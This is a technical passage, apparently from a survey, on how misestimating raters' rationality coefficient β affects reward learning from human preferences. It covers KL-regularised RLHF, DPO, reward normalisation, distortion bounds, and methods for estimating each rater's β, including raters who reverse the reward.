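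The proposition would hold if every candidate reward gave the pair a gap of the same size. Giving all the reward vectors the same length, as in the gridworld, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the rater's chosen path crosses one more red tile and one more blue tile than the other path. A true reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives a gap of 1. A reward of 0.71 for each colour has the same length but gives a gap of 1.41, so it fits her choice better. The simulations therefore support erring low more than the proofs do.

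### What a low β costs

Developers who underestimate β collect more answers than they need. In the earlier example, either A or B is better by 1, and here the raters' true β is 1. A modeller keeps asking raters to choose until her posterior probability that one option is better reaches 99%. Her odds in favour of the leading option are exp(assumed β × lead), where the lead is how many more picks it has than the other option, so the lower her assumed β, the larger the lead she needs before she stops.

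| Assumed β | Lead needed | Average number of picks | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 50 | over 99.999% |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 88% |

If she assumes β = 0.2, she pays for nearly five times as many answers as she needs to reach her own standard. If she assumes β = 3, she stops after about three answers and is 99.8% certain, but she is wrong 12% of the time. Which mistake is worse depends on how much an answer costs and how much harm an error does.

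If a learner can't ask for more comparisons, assuming a low β makes her discount even strong evidence. Suppose she starts 90% sure that B is better, and then ten raters in a row pick A. At β = 1, her posterior for A is 99.96%. At β = 0.2, it is only 45%, so she still leans towards B.

Assuming too low a β can also distort the reward in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose the modeller knows that no reward gap is larger than 1, and raters with β = 2 judge two pairs with true gaps of 0.5 and 1. The log-odds of their choices are 1 and 2. If she assumes β = 0.5, these log-odds imply gaps of 2 and 4. Both exceed the limit, so with enough answers both estimates end up at 1, and a moderate preference looks the same as a strong one. If she assumes β = 4 instead, she gets 0.25 and 0.5, which are too small but still in the right ratio. With plenty of data and a cap on rewards, assuming too low a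 β can therefore be worse than assuming too high a β, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

### Choosing what to ask

The assumed β also affects which question the program selects next. Ghosal and colleagues had it select the question with the largest expected information gain, which is how far the answer should move the posterior on average. In the example with a gap of 1 in either direction, one comparison from a rater with β = 10 provides almost 1 bit, enough to settle a question with even odds. It provides 0.16 bits at β = 1 and only 0.002 bits at β = 0.1.

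In the main test of this, the simulated person's true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A program that assumes β = 1 for all three overestimates how reliable the demonstrations are and underestimates how reliable the comparisons are. The test covered every combination of default and correct β for choosing the question and for interpreting the answer. The β used for choosing had a large effect on the result, because the default made the program pass over comparisons, the most reliable kind of feedback. So underestimating β for comparisons can do damage by steering the program away from them, even when it is harmless for interpreting them.

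The β used for interpreting feedback became more important when the assumed β was 10 for every type of feedback and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The program still mostly requested demonstrations, which were now the most reliable type, but it gave them far too much weight.

Even when all kinds of feedback shared one β, demonstrations were the most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A noisy person who can steer anywhere often takes a path that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit her to two paths that distinguish between the candidate rewards.

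Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each person worked with five lists assigning points to tile colours, giving five demonstrations for every list, then five comparisons for every list. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each colour. The researchers estimated β from four of the lists and tested the inferred reward on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

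Fitting β beat the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and by more when the program chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). The difference wasn't significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered nearly perfectly. The study is therefore evidence that a wrong β hurts when the feedback is noisy, but it found no clear harm for the kind of feedback that RLHF mostly uses. Rating language model outputs is usually harder than counting coloured tiles, and raters aren't given the reward function first. With only seven participants, the estimates could depend heavily on who took part.

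### Errors that lean one way

A wrong β misstates how much noise there is in raters' choices. Raters can also depart from the model in a consistent direction, and developers may hope that a lower β will account for that too. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with three simulated biases. A myopic person undervalues later rewards, a person with "extremal" bias gives too much weight to the most intense moments, and an optimistic person overrates the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person chose with β = 1 according to their own distorted values, so no β exactly described their choices in terms of the true reward.

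For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for the myopic and extremal biases but not for optimism. For a person who was both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a program given the exact biases. Part of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to misleading demonstrations. On myopic demonstrations, a default of 0.5 did almost as well as a fitted β, and a default of 5 did worse than 1. For comparisons by a myopic person, fitting helped over a narrower range of biases, and for emergency stops it made no significant difference.

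They traced the failures to two problems. First, the best-fitting β for the optimistic person varied widely between reward functions, so an estimate from the calibration rewards didn't carry over to other rewards. Second, at some extreme settings, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could single out the true one. This happened with strong optimism, where every candidate fitted badly, and with strong myopia, where some fitted closely.

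With comparisons, assuming a low β delays the error but does not prevent it. Suppose one answer is better by 1, but 60% of raters share a bias that makes them pick the worse one. After 100 picks, the worse answer leads by 20, and a model that assumes a β of 0.05 gives it a posterior probability of only 73%. After 1,000 picks, the lead is 200 and the probability is 99.995%. Horter and colleagues lower β only for comparisons in which the chosen answer looks biased, so that sound judgments keep their weight.

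*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of error. In its simulations, the learner's beliefs about a partly hidden world were off by a fixed amount. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but didn't remove the effect of the wrong beliefs.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the assumed human model, not just in its temperature, affect the inferred reward. They studied maximum-likelihood inference from demonstrations and measured the model's error by the KL divergence between a person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They assumed that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which sets aside the problem of scale.

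In the worst case, a tiny modelling error can make the inferred reward very wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any dataset, there could be a person who almost matches the assumed model and is most likely to take exactly the observed actions, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She behaves as the model assumes unless her reward parameter is almost zero, in which case she favours a narrow interval around the number she picked by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the overall difference between person and model is negligible, but her pick is strong evidence that her parameter is almost zero, which could not be inferred from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since her bias has to fall exactly where the data happen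 to be.

They also prove a reassuring result. Suppose the log-probability of each choice curves downwards everywhere, as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some amount c. Then

$$\text{expected squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}$$

For a single Bradley-Terry comparison with β = 1, the curvature at a gap g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)). This is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so the multiplier 2/c is about 10 if no gap can exceed 1, but about 300 if gaps can reach 5. The guarantee is weakest for strong preferences because the logistic curve is nearly flat there.

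In simulated gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the assumed model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. They moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation, and the reward error shrank as the model got closer. None of these tests varied β on its own. In the test with real players, the better models also contained more of the policy they were meant to approximate, and developers don't have such a policy for real raters.

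## When does the reward scale matter once the reward model is trained?

If all raters share one β and the fit assumes a different one, the rewards estimated by maximum likelihood are all off by the same factor. Whether that matters depends on what developers do with the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in that use.

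The table applies this test to six uses, first when one factor multiplies all rewards and then when the factor varies between prompts, raters or reward models.

| Use | One factor on all rewards | Factors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N answers to a prompt | Same result | Same result if they vary only between prompts |
| Training with a KL penalty | Different result | Different result |
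| Choosing a model by its average reward over prompts | Same result | Can differ |
| Adding a helpfulness and a safety reward | Same result | Can differ |
| Declining to answer below a fixed reward | Can differ | Can differ |
| Choosing between a sure result and a gamble | Same result | Can differ |

The reward scale doesn't matter in the simplest case, best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the second answer wins whether they are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7 or 2, 11 and 7.

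### Training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers look for the policy π (the probabilities with which the language model gives each answer) that has the highest average reward after subtracting λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For one prompt, they maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define

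$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. If we put this into J, the starting policy cancels:

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy. The reward enters π\* only as r/λ, so multiplying both the rewards and λ by ten leaves π\* unchanged.

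For two answers A and B with a learned reward gap g, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(g/λ). Suppose λ is 0.5, the true gap is 2 and the raters have β = 1. A reward model fitted with β = 1 learns a gap of 2, and training multiplies the odds by e⁴, or 54.6. If the raters are noisier, with β = 0.5, a reward model fitted the same way learns a gap of 1 and the factor is only 7.4. If the starting model writes B ten times as often as A, training on the first raters' labels produces a model that writes A about five times as often as B. Training on the noisier raters' labels produces a model that still writes B more often, although most of those raters prefer A. Halving λ to 0.25 raises the factor for the noisier raters to 54.6.

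The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak. A reward error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and by 148 when λ is 0.1.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards does not change the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this for any function of the prompt alone. Adding such a function to the reward multiplies the numerator of π\* and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

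Developers could avoid the problem of scale by fixing a KL budget, which limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, instead of the penalty weight λ. The policy with the highest average reward within that budget is the same for r and for 10r. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that every solution with a penalty is also a solution for some budget, and vice versa. Rescaling the reward only changes which λ corresponds to each budget.

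### The same confounding in DPO

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but its fit contains the same three quantities. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of A over B:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

When a rater picks A, the DPO loss is −log σ(λh). This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison, with λh in place of the log-odds. If there are many answers per pair and the model is flexible enough, the best fit matches the raters' actual log-odds, which are β times the true gap d. So λh = βd, and

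$$h=\frac{\beta d}{\lambda}$$

Training a reward model first and then adding the KL penalty gives the same result. With d = 2 and λ = 0.5, h is 4 if the raters have β = 1, and h is 2 if they have β = 0.5.

A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the best will therefore tend to pick a smaller one when the raters are noisier, which corrects for the noise without measuring it. A well-tuned λ of 0.25 could then mean either that the best policy lies far from the starting model or that the raters were careless.

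The formula fails if the model orders every training pair correctly. In that case h depends on when training stops, as the gaps of a reward model do.

### What normalising the rewards repairs

Developers often normalise rewards before reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) describe this as a step for stability in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier projects that shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt, to reduce their variance. This shift doesn't change the optimal policy, so it can't correct the scale.

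Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation corrects a difference in scale. Suppose careful raters lead to rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for three answers, and noisier raters lead to 0, 1 and 2. After division, both sets become 0, 1.22 and 2.45, so the same λ gives the same policy. The division removes any factor common to all the rewards, whether it came from rater noise, the length of training or a penalty on large rewards.

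Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can't remove scale factors that differ within the data. If one group of prompts had careful raters and another had careless ones, the second group's reward gaps are still too small after the division. The result also depends on which answers the developers used to compute the standard deviation. If those answers were nearly alike, the division turns trivial differences between them into large differences in reward.

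Dividing the rewards by a separate standard deviation for each prompt would equalise the groups, but the rewards would then have the same spread when one answer is dangerous as when one answer has a typo.

### Uses that depend on relative scale

Developers who want an assistant to be both helpful and safe may train a reward model for each quality and add the two outputs. Suppose response A is better than response B by 2 in helpfulness, and B is better than A by 3 in safety, in units that the developers consider equal, so B should win by 1. If the helpfulness raters have β = 1 and the safety raters have β = 0.5, the learned gaps are 2 and 1.5, and A wins by 0.5. Adjusting λ changes how strongly training favours A but never makes it favour B.

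Standardising the helpfulness and safety rewards gives them equal spread, which amounts to a decision about their importance. If nearly all the sample answers are safe, small differences in safety will count as much as large differences in helpfulness. Asking raters which answer they prefer overall would give better evidence for the weights, since those choices reflect how they trade helpfulness against safety.

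A threshold is more sensitive to the reward scale. Suppose an assistant declines to answer when its best answer has a reward below 1. If noisier raters halve the learned rewards, an answer that should score 1.6 gets 0.8, and the assistant withholds it. Standardising the rewards restores the unit, but the zero point is still arbitrary for every prompt. One remedy is to include the refusal among the answers that raters compare. The assistant can then decline when the refusal has the highest reward for that prompt, a rule that depends only on the order of the rewards.

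Multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change whether an agent prefers a sure result or a gamble. The choice can change, though, if some comparisons are noisier than others. Suppose a coding agent can apply a small patch (reward 1) or attempt a rewrite that has a 40% chance of working (reward 2) and otherwise breaks the program (reward 0). The rewrite has an expected reward of 0.8, so the patch is better. But if the raters who compared the patch with the broken program had half the β of those who compared the working rewrite with the broken program, the patch gets a learned reward of 0.5. This is less than the rewrite's 0.8, so the agent attempts the rewrite.

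### What orderings leave out

Averaging over prompts raises the same difficulty more broadly. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, improving its answer to one can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of the prompts, although the overall loss fell.

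To make such trade-offs well, developers need to know how much each improvement is worth. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another makes two small improvements, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. They prove that no algorithm given only which answer is better can always select the most preferred model. They argue that Bradley-Terry rewards may not help, because nearly everyone will prefer an answer without the medical error, just as nearly everyone will prefer one without an obvious spelling mistake, so both gaps look equally large.

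An alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these payments predicted held-out payments with a squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained with DPO on the raters' choices. The comparison favours the first model, because only that model was trained on amounts of money, which the test measured. The payments were also hypothetical.

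Whitfill and Slocum also cite the fact that the payments didn't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weak because Bradley-Terry requires the noise on a given pair to be logistic but allows any distribution of gaps across pairs.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the possible loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining. They assume that later training only changes which strategy the model uses for which question, and that the model can't recognise every question well enough to use the best strategy for each. The table adds numbers to one of their examples, in which the model must use one strategy for all three questions.

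| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total, but standard RLHF would choose the direct strategy because it beats each of the others on two questions out of three. If the careful strategy were worth 0.1 on question 3 instead of 0.8, every comparison would come out the same, but the direct strategy would be best. So even perfect, unlimited comparisons can't show which strategy to use. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best possible result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

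This theorem assumes that raters never make mistakes, but how often raters make mistakes gives information about the size of a gap. On question 3, a rater with β = 2 would pick the careful strategy over the direct one 83% of the time if the gap were 0.8, and 55% if it were 0.1. If the noise curve were known and β were the same for all questions, enough repeated answers would reveal the totals.

Zhao and colleagues reply that noise may not track the strength of a preference, and that developers would have to know in advance how the two are related. The first point is serious, because a rater with β = 0.25 on question 3 would pick the careful strategy only 55% of the time even if the gap were 0.8.

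In another version of Bradley-Terry, the probability of picking A is A's utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Doubling both utilities on one question leaves the pick rates unchanged, so choices can't show which questions have the most at stake. The worst-case loss in this version grows linearly with the number of strategies.

Their practical concern is reasoning. Backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its steps, resembles the careful strategy because it does slightly worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But using only correct answers excludes the cases where a rater would have preferred backtracking because it reached the right answer.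 The test therefore shows a bias against unnecessary backtracking, but not how often raters would prefer backtracking across a full dataset.

They think the most promising remedy is a small amount of scored feedback, such as flags on especially bad answers. They cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor and needs a number of scores that grows only as the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

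### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility can be lost when users disagree. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for all users. (They call β a temperature, but it multiplies the utility gap, so it is the rationality coefficient.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Because the range of utilities is fixed, a change in the reward scale can't offset a change in β here.

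If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The guarantee is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10, so it gets worse as users become more reliable. This happens because of the shape of the logistic curve. At low β the curve is almost straight over the whole range of gaps, so the pick rate is close to an average of how much people care. At high β it flattens, and someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour barely counts for more.

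For example, suppose 32% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 68% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With β = 10, users pick A about 50% of the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent, yet A's average utility is 4.7 times B's. The bounds assume unlimited data. With few answers, noisier users have a drawback that these numbers don't include.

Standard RLHF does worse than the best possible method. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the expression above, which is 25 at β = 10. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the example behind this result, one answer appears in almost every comparison, so the reward model fits that answer well and gets the order of two rarer answers wrong. The starting model almost never writes the common answer, so the KL limit leaves only the two rarer ones to choose between.

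Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. It achieves the lower bound exactly, with or without a KL limit. The exponential result depends on comparison pairs that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the starting model, as they do in the usual procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

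### Tuning λ on held-out quality

A practitioner doesn't need to know β to correct for a factor common to all rewards. She can train with several values of λ, measure the quality of each resulting model on held-out prompts, and keep the best. Only the ratio of reward scale to λ affects the optimal policy, so a search over λ covers every possible scale, regardless of whether the raters were noisy or training ran long.

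Çağatan and Akgün used this kind of search for a related coefficient, the weight on a bonus for varied answers that replaced the KL penalty. They compared settings by win rate against reference summaries, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. For their smallest model, at a low learning rate, a coefficient of zero did about as well as the others. At zero, the formula for the best policy puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer. Real training stops well before that, so the learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the model moves.

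Tuning λ can't correct for rater noise that varies between prompts. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 1 on each of two prompts, but the raters have β = 2 on the first prompt and β = 0.5 on the second. At λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 54.6 on the first prompt and 2.7 on the second. At λ = 1, the factors are 7.4 and 1.6, and no single λ makes them equal.

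Combining helpfulness and safety rewards requires a weight, and deciding when to decline to answer requires a threshold. Developers can tune both on held-out data, but they have to do so separately from λ. The gamble with the rewrite stays wrong at every λ, because the error is in the ratio of the reward gaps, which λ does not change.

Researchers usually measure held-out quality by win rate, which counts the comparisons a model wins. Fixing a dangerous medical answer and fixing a spelling mistake each add one win, so a search guided by win rates can't recover the difference in value that the original comparisons left out.

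## How can each rater's rationality be estimated?

Tuning λ corrects for noise that all raters share, but correcting for differences between raters requires an estimate of each rater's β. A rater's choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so estimating β requires more information. Developers can have the rater judge pairs with known reward gaps, or compare her choices with those of other raters who judge by the same reward.

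### Calibration with a known reward

When the gaps are known, β is the only unknown in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let dᵢ be the known gap of pair i (the reward of the first option minus that of the second), and let yᵢ be 1 if the rater picks the first option and 0 if she picks the second. The likelihood is highest at the β̂ for which

$$\sum_i d_i\, y_i = \sum_i d_i\, \sigma(\hat\beta d_i)$$

The left side is the sum of the gaps over the pairs in which she picked the first option, and the right side is the expected value of that sum for a rater with β = β̂. If every gap is 1 and she picks the better option in 15 of 20 pairs, then σ(β̂) must be 0.75, so β̂ is ln 3, or about 1.10.

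*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses this estimator with four calibration rewards and five answers for each, so 20 answers in total. In simulation, the mean error in β was 0.06 for comparisons, which Ghosal and colleagues call highly accurate. A single estimate is probably much less accurate than that. The standard error of β̂ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

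where pᵢ is the probability that she picks the first option. For the rater with 15 out of 20, this is 0.52. Even with the best possible choice of gaps, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β. The reported 0.06 may come from averaging over raters with low β, or from errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

If a rater makes no mistakes, her β has no finite estimate, because a higher β always fits her answers better. With β = 2 and gaps of 2, a rater makes no mistakes in about 70% of rounds of 20 answers. Calibration pairs therefore need to be close enough for the rater to get some of them wrong.

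Getting a person to judge by someone else's reward is harder. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they can "incept" a reward function into a human's head. They note that calibration has worked with people in a driving simulator, but expect it to be difficult in other settings. Their task with coloured tiles was an easy case because people only had to add up points.

For language models, a developer could give raters a scoring guide that assigns points for accuracy and brevity. The estimated β would then describe how reliably raters apply the guide, and they may be more or less reliable when they judge by their own preferences. The estimate would also be in the guide's units. In the tile experiments, every reward vector had length 1, so calibration and learning used the same unit, but a scoring guide and a rater's own preferences have no such shared unit.

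Crowdsourcing platforms often test workers on questions with agreed answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that such questions are often unavailable and cost money to ask. The agreed answers also show only which option is better, not by how much, so the test measures a worker's error rate but not her β.

Payments avoid the need to adopt a reward, because people already value money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who must divide something up among agents without knowing what each allocation costs them. The planner asks an agent to choose between allocations A and B, which come with different payments. The log-odds of A are

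$$\beta\,(\text{extra payment for A} - \text{extra cost of A})$$

The planner knows the payments, so it can estimate β as the amount each extra pound adds to the log-odds of choosing an allocation. Suppose an agent picks A half the time when both allocations pay her the same and 73% of the time when A pays her £2 more. Her log-odds of picking A rise from 0 to about 1, so her β is about 0.5 per pound. This method assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to her in every choice. As with the millionaire's lottery choices, a low β could reflect either carelessness or wealth.

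### Ratios from a shared reward

If two raters judge the same pair by the same reward, their choices give the ratio of their β's without any calibration. Suppose one picks the better answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Each is the rater's β times the same reward gap, so the gap cancels when we divide, and the first rater's β is 3.4 times the second's. The individual β's still depend on the gap. They are 1.39 and 0.41 if it is 1, and 0.69 and 0.20 if it is 2.

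Estimating the ratio of two raters' rationality takes a lot of data when one of them answers almost at random. With 100 answers from each rater, the standard error of the second rater's log-odds is 0.20, half the estimate. These results would be compatible with a true ratio of 2 or of 10.

The calculation also works only when all pairs have the same gap. Suppose two raters have β = 2 and β = 0.5, and half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 4. The raters pick the better answer 87% and 72% of the time overall. Converting these averages into log-odds gives a ratio of about 2, although the true ratio is 4. The more reliable rater is almost perfect on the pairs with a gap of 4, so her average understates how much more reliable she is.

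Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate the rewards and the rationality ratios together. They say the method needs no extra calibration data or assumptions if the raters have the same utilities. But that is a strong assumption for raters of language models, who may want different things.

Yamagata and colleagues also find that assuming equally rational raters makes the learned utilities less accurate. This can happen even when every rater judges every pair. If the earlier raters with β = 2 and β = 0.5 give equal numbers of answers on two pairs with utility gaps of 1 and 4, together they pick the better option 75% and 94% of the time. A fit that assumes β = 1 for both raters estimates the gaps as 1.11 and 2.76, so the second gap looks 2.5 times as large as the first instead of 4 times. In Yamagata and colleagues' experiments, trainers compared actions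 and an agent used the learned utilities as its reward. Estimating each trainer's rationality gave better results than assuming they were all equally rational.

### Fitting the rewards and the raters together

With many raters and many pairs, a joint fit finds all the rewards and β's at once. If rater sᵢ picked answer wᵢ over answer lᵢ in comparison i, the likelihood is

$$L(r,\beta_1,\ldots,\beta_M)=\prod_i \sigma\big(\beta_{s_i}\,[\,r(w_i)-r(l_i)\,]\big)$$

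A program can estimate the rewards and each rater's β by alternating between two steps until the values stop changing. The first step holds the rewards fixed and fits each β, which is the calibration problem again. The second holds the β's fixed and fits the rewards with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, except that each reward gap is multiplied by the rater's β. This procedure may not find the best fit, because the likelihood can have several peaks.

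Shejole and colleagues use a version in which every step has an exact formula. In each round, they replace the logarithm of the logistic function with a parabola that touches it at the current estimate. The update for a rater is then

$$\beta_s \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i}$$

Here dᵢ is the current gap in favour of the answer she picked, which is negative if she picked the one with the lower reward. ηᵢ is her current β times dᵢ. For example, suppose she picks the better answer in 8 of 10 pairs, all with a gap of 1. Starting from β = 1, the updates give 1.30, 1.36 and 1.38, converging to ln 4 (about 1.386).

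The program solves a set of linear equations to get the rewards. To fix their unit, it rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts the β's to compensate. Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next and that the procedure converges to a stationary point. They report that it beat several other methods on real and synthetic data, especially when many workers answered at random.

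They describe a worker with β = 1 as perfect, but with a reward gap of 1 she would still pick the worse answer 27% of the time. In Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, each worker instead has a probability q of answering as an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater would, and otherwise answers as a rater with the opposite reward would. If q is 0.8, she never picks the better answer more than 80% of the time, however large the gap. Under the β model, her accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows, so mistakes on very easy pairs are evidence for Crowd-BT.

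A joint fit can compare raters only if their answers are connected. If one rater judges only poems and another judges only tax advice, doubling all the reward gaps between poems and halving the first rater's β changes no prediction. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rewards and the β's can be identified, apart from a common scale, a constant and a sign, if a chain of comparisons links all the options and a chain of shared comparisons with non-zero reward gaps links all the raters.

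The second condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose one rater compares A with B and B with C, with log-odds of 1 each time, and another compares only A with C, also with log-odds of 1. They share no pair, but the first rater's log-odds for A over C would be 1 + 1 = 2, so her β is twice the other's. Raters who share no pair can also be compared if the reward function is simple enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, each rater's answers to varied pairs determine her β times the weights, and comparing these products gives the ratio of the β's. A large neural network assumes much less about the reward, so it may constrain this ratio only weakly.

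### Raters who reverse the reward

A negative β describes a rater who tends to pick the worse answer, perhaps because she has misread the instructions. At β = −1 and a reward gap of 1, she picks the better answer 27% of the time. Her answers are as informative as those of a rater with β = 1 if the fit reverses them.

Flipping the signs of every β and every reward changes no prediction. Comparison data therefore can't distinguish three reliable raters and one who reverses the reward from one reliable rater and three who reverse the negated reward. Choosing between these explanations requires outside information, such as one trusted rater, a few questions with agreed answers, or an assumption that most raters are reliable.

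Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, depends on most raters being reliable. A neural network learns a reward from comparisons between recordings of an agent's behaviour, and each rater has a β, called trust, that can be positive or negative. The method divides all the trust values by the largest in absolute size, so they lie between −1 and 1. Training raises the trust of raters who agree with the current reward and lowers the trust of those who disagree. If the reward initially favours the wrong behaviour, training therefore makes the error worse.

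They therefore start every reward at zero and trust all raters equally. The first training step is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which follows the majority. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed the right way in 200 simulated runs, compared with a version that started from large random rewards.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
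| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

One experiment covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero gave the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

In these mixtures, every reliable rater had a β of 1 and every reversed rater had a β of −1, so the number of each was enough to predict the direction of the first step. In general, that direction depends on the majority of answers, which can differ from the majority of raters. If three raters have β = 0.2 and two have β = −1, the five together pick the better answer only 44% of the time at a reward gap of 1, so the learned reward starts in the wrong direction even though most raters have a positive β.

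Hosseini and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks. In one, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and one of the four raters tended to prefer the worse attempt, on average as strongly as the others preferred the better one. The agent trained with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent given the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method they built on, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half the success rate of signed trust. Signed trust can learn from a reversed rater's answers by giving that rater a negative β, while filtering can at best discard them.

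This was clearest in a walking task with 500 comparisons. With two reliable raters and three random ones, the agent scored 263. Replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised the score to 533. Similar replacements helped in three of the four cases the researchers could compare, though they ran each mixture only five times.

Reversing a rater's answers only works if she is consistently wrong. When the simulated rater reversed the reward on a random half of her answers, the trust assigned to her settled near zero. Because a program generated all the labels from the same formula that the method assumes, the experiments can't show how often real raters behave like the simulated ones. A person with a negative β may just have different tastes, in which case reversing her answers would misrepresent what she wants.

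### How much weight each answer gets

Once the fit has a β for each rater, it weights their answers automatically. Let g be the current gap between the answer a rater picked and the one she rejected. Her contribution to the log-likelihood is log σ(βg), and its slope with respect to g is

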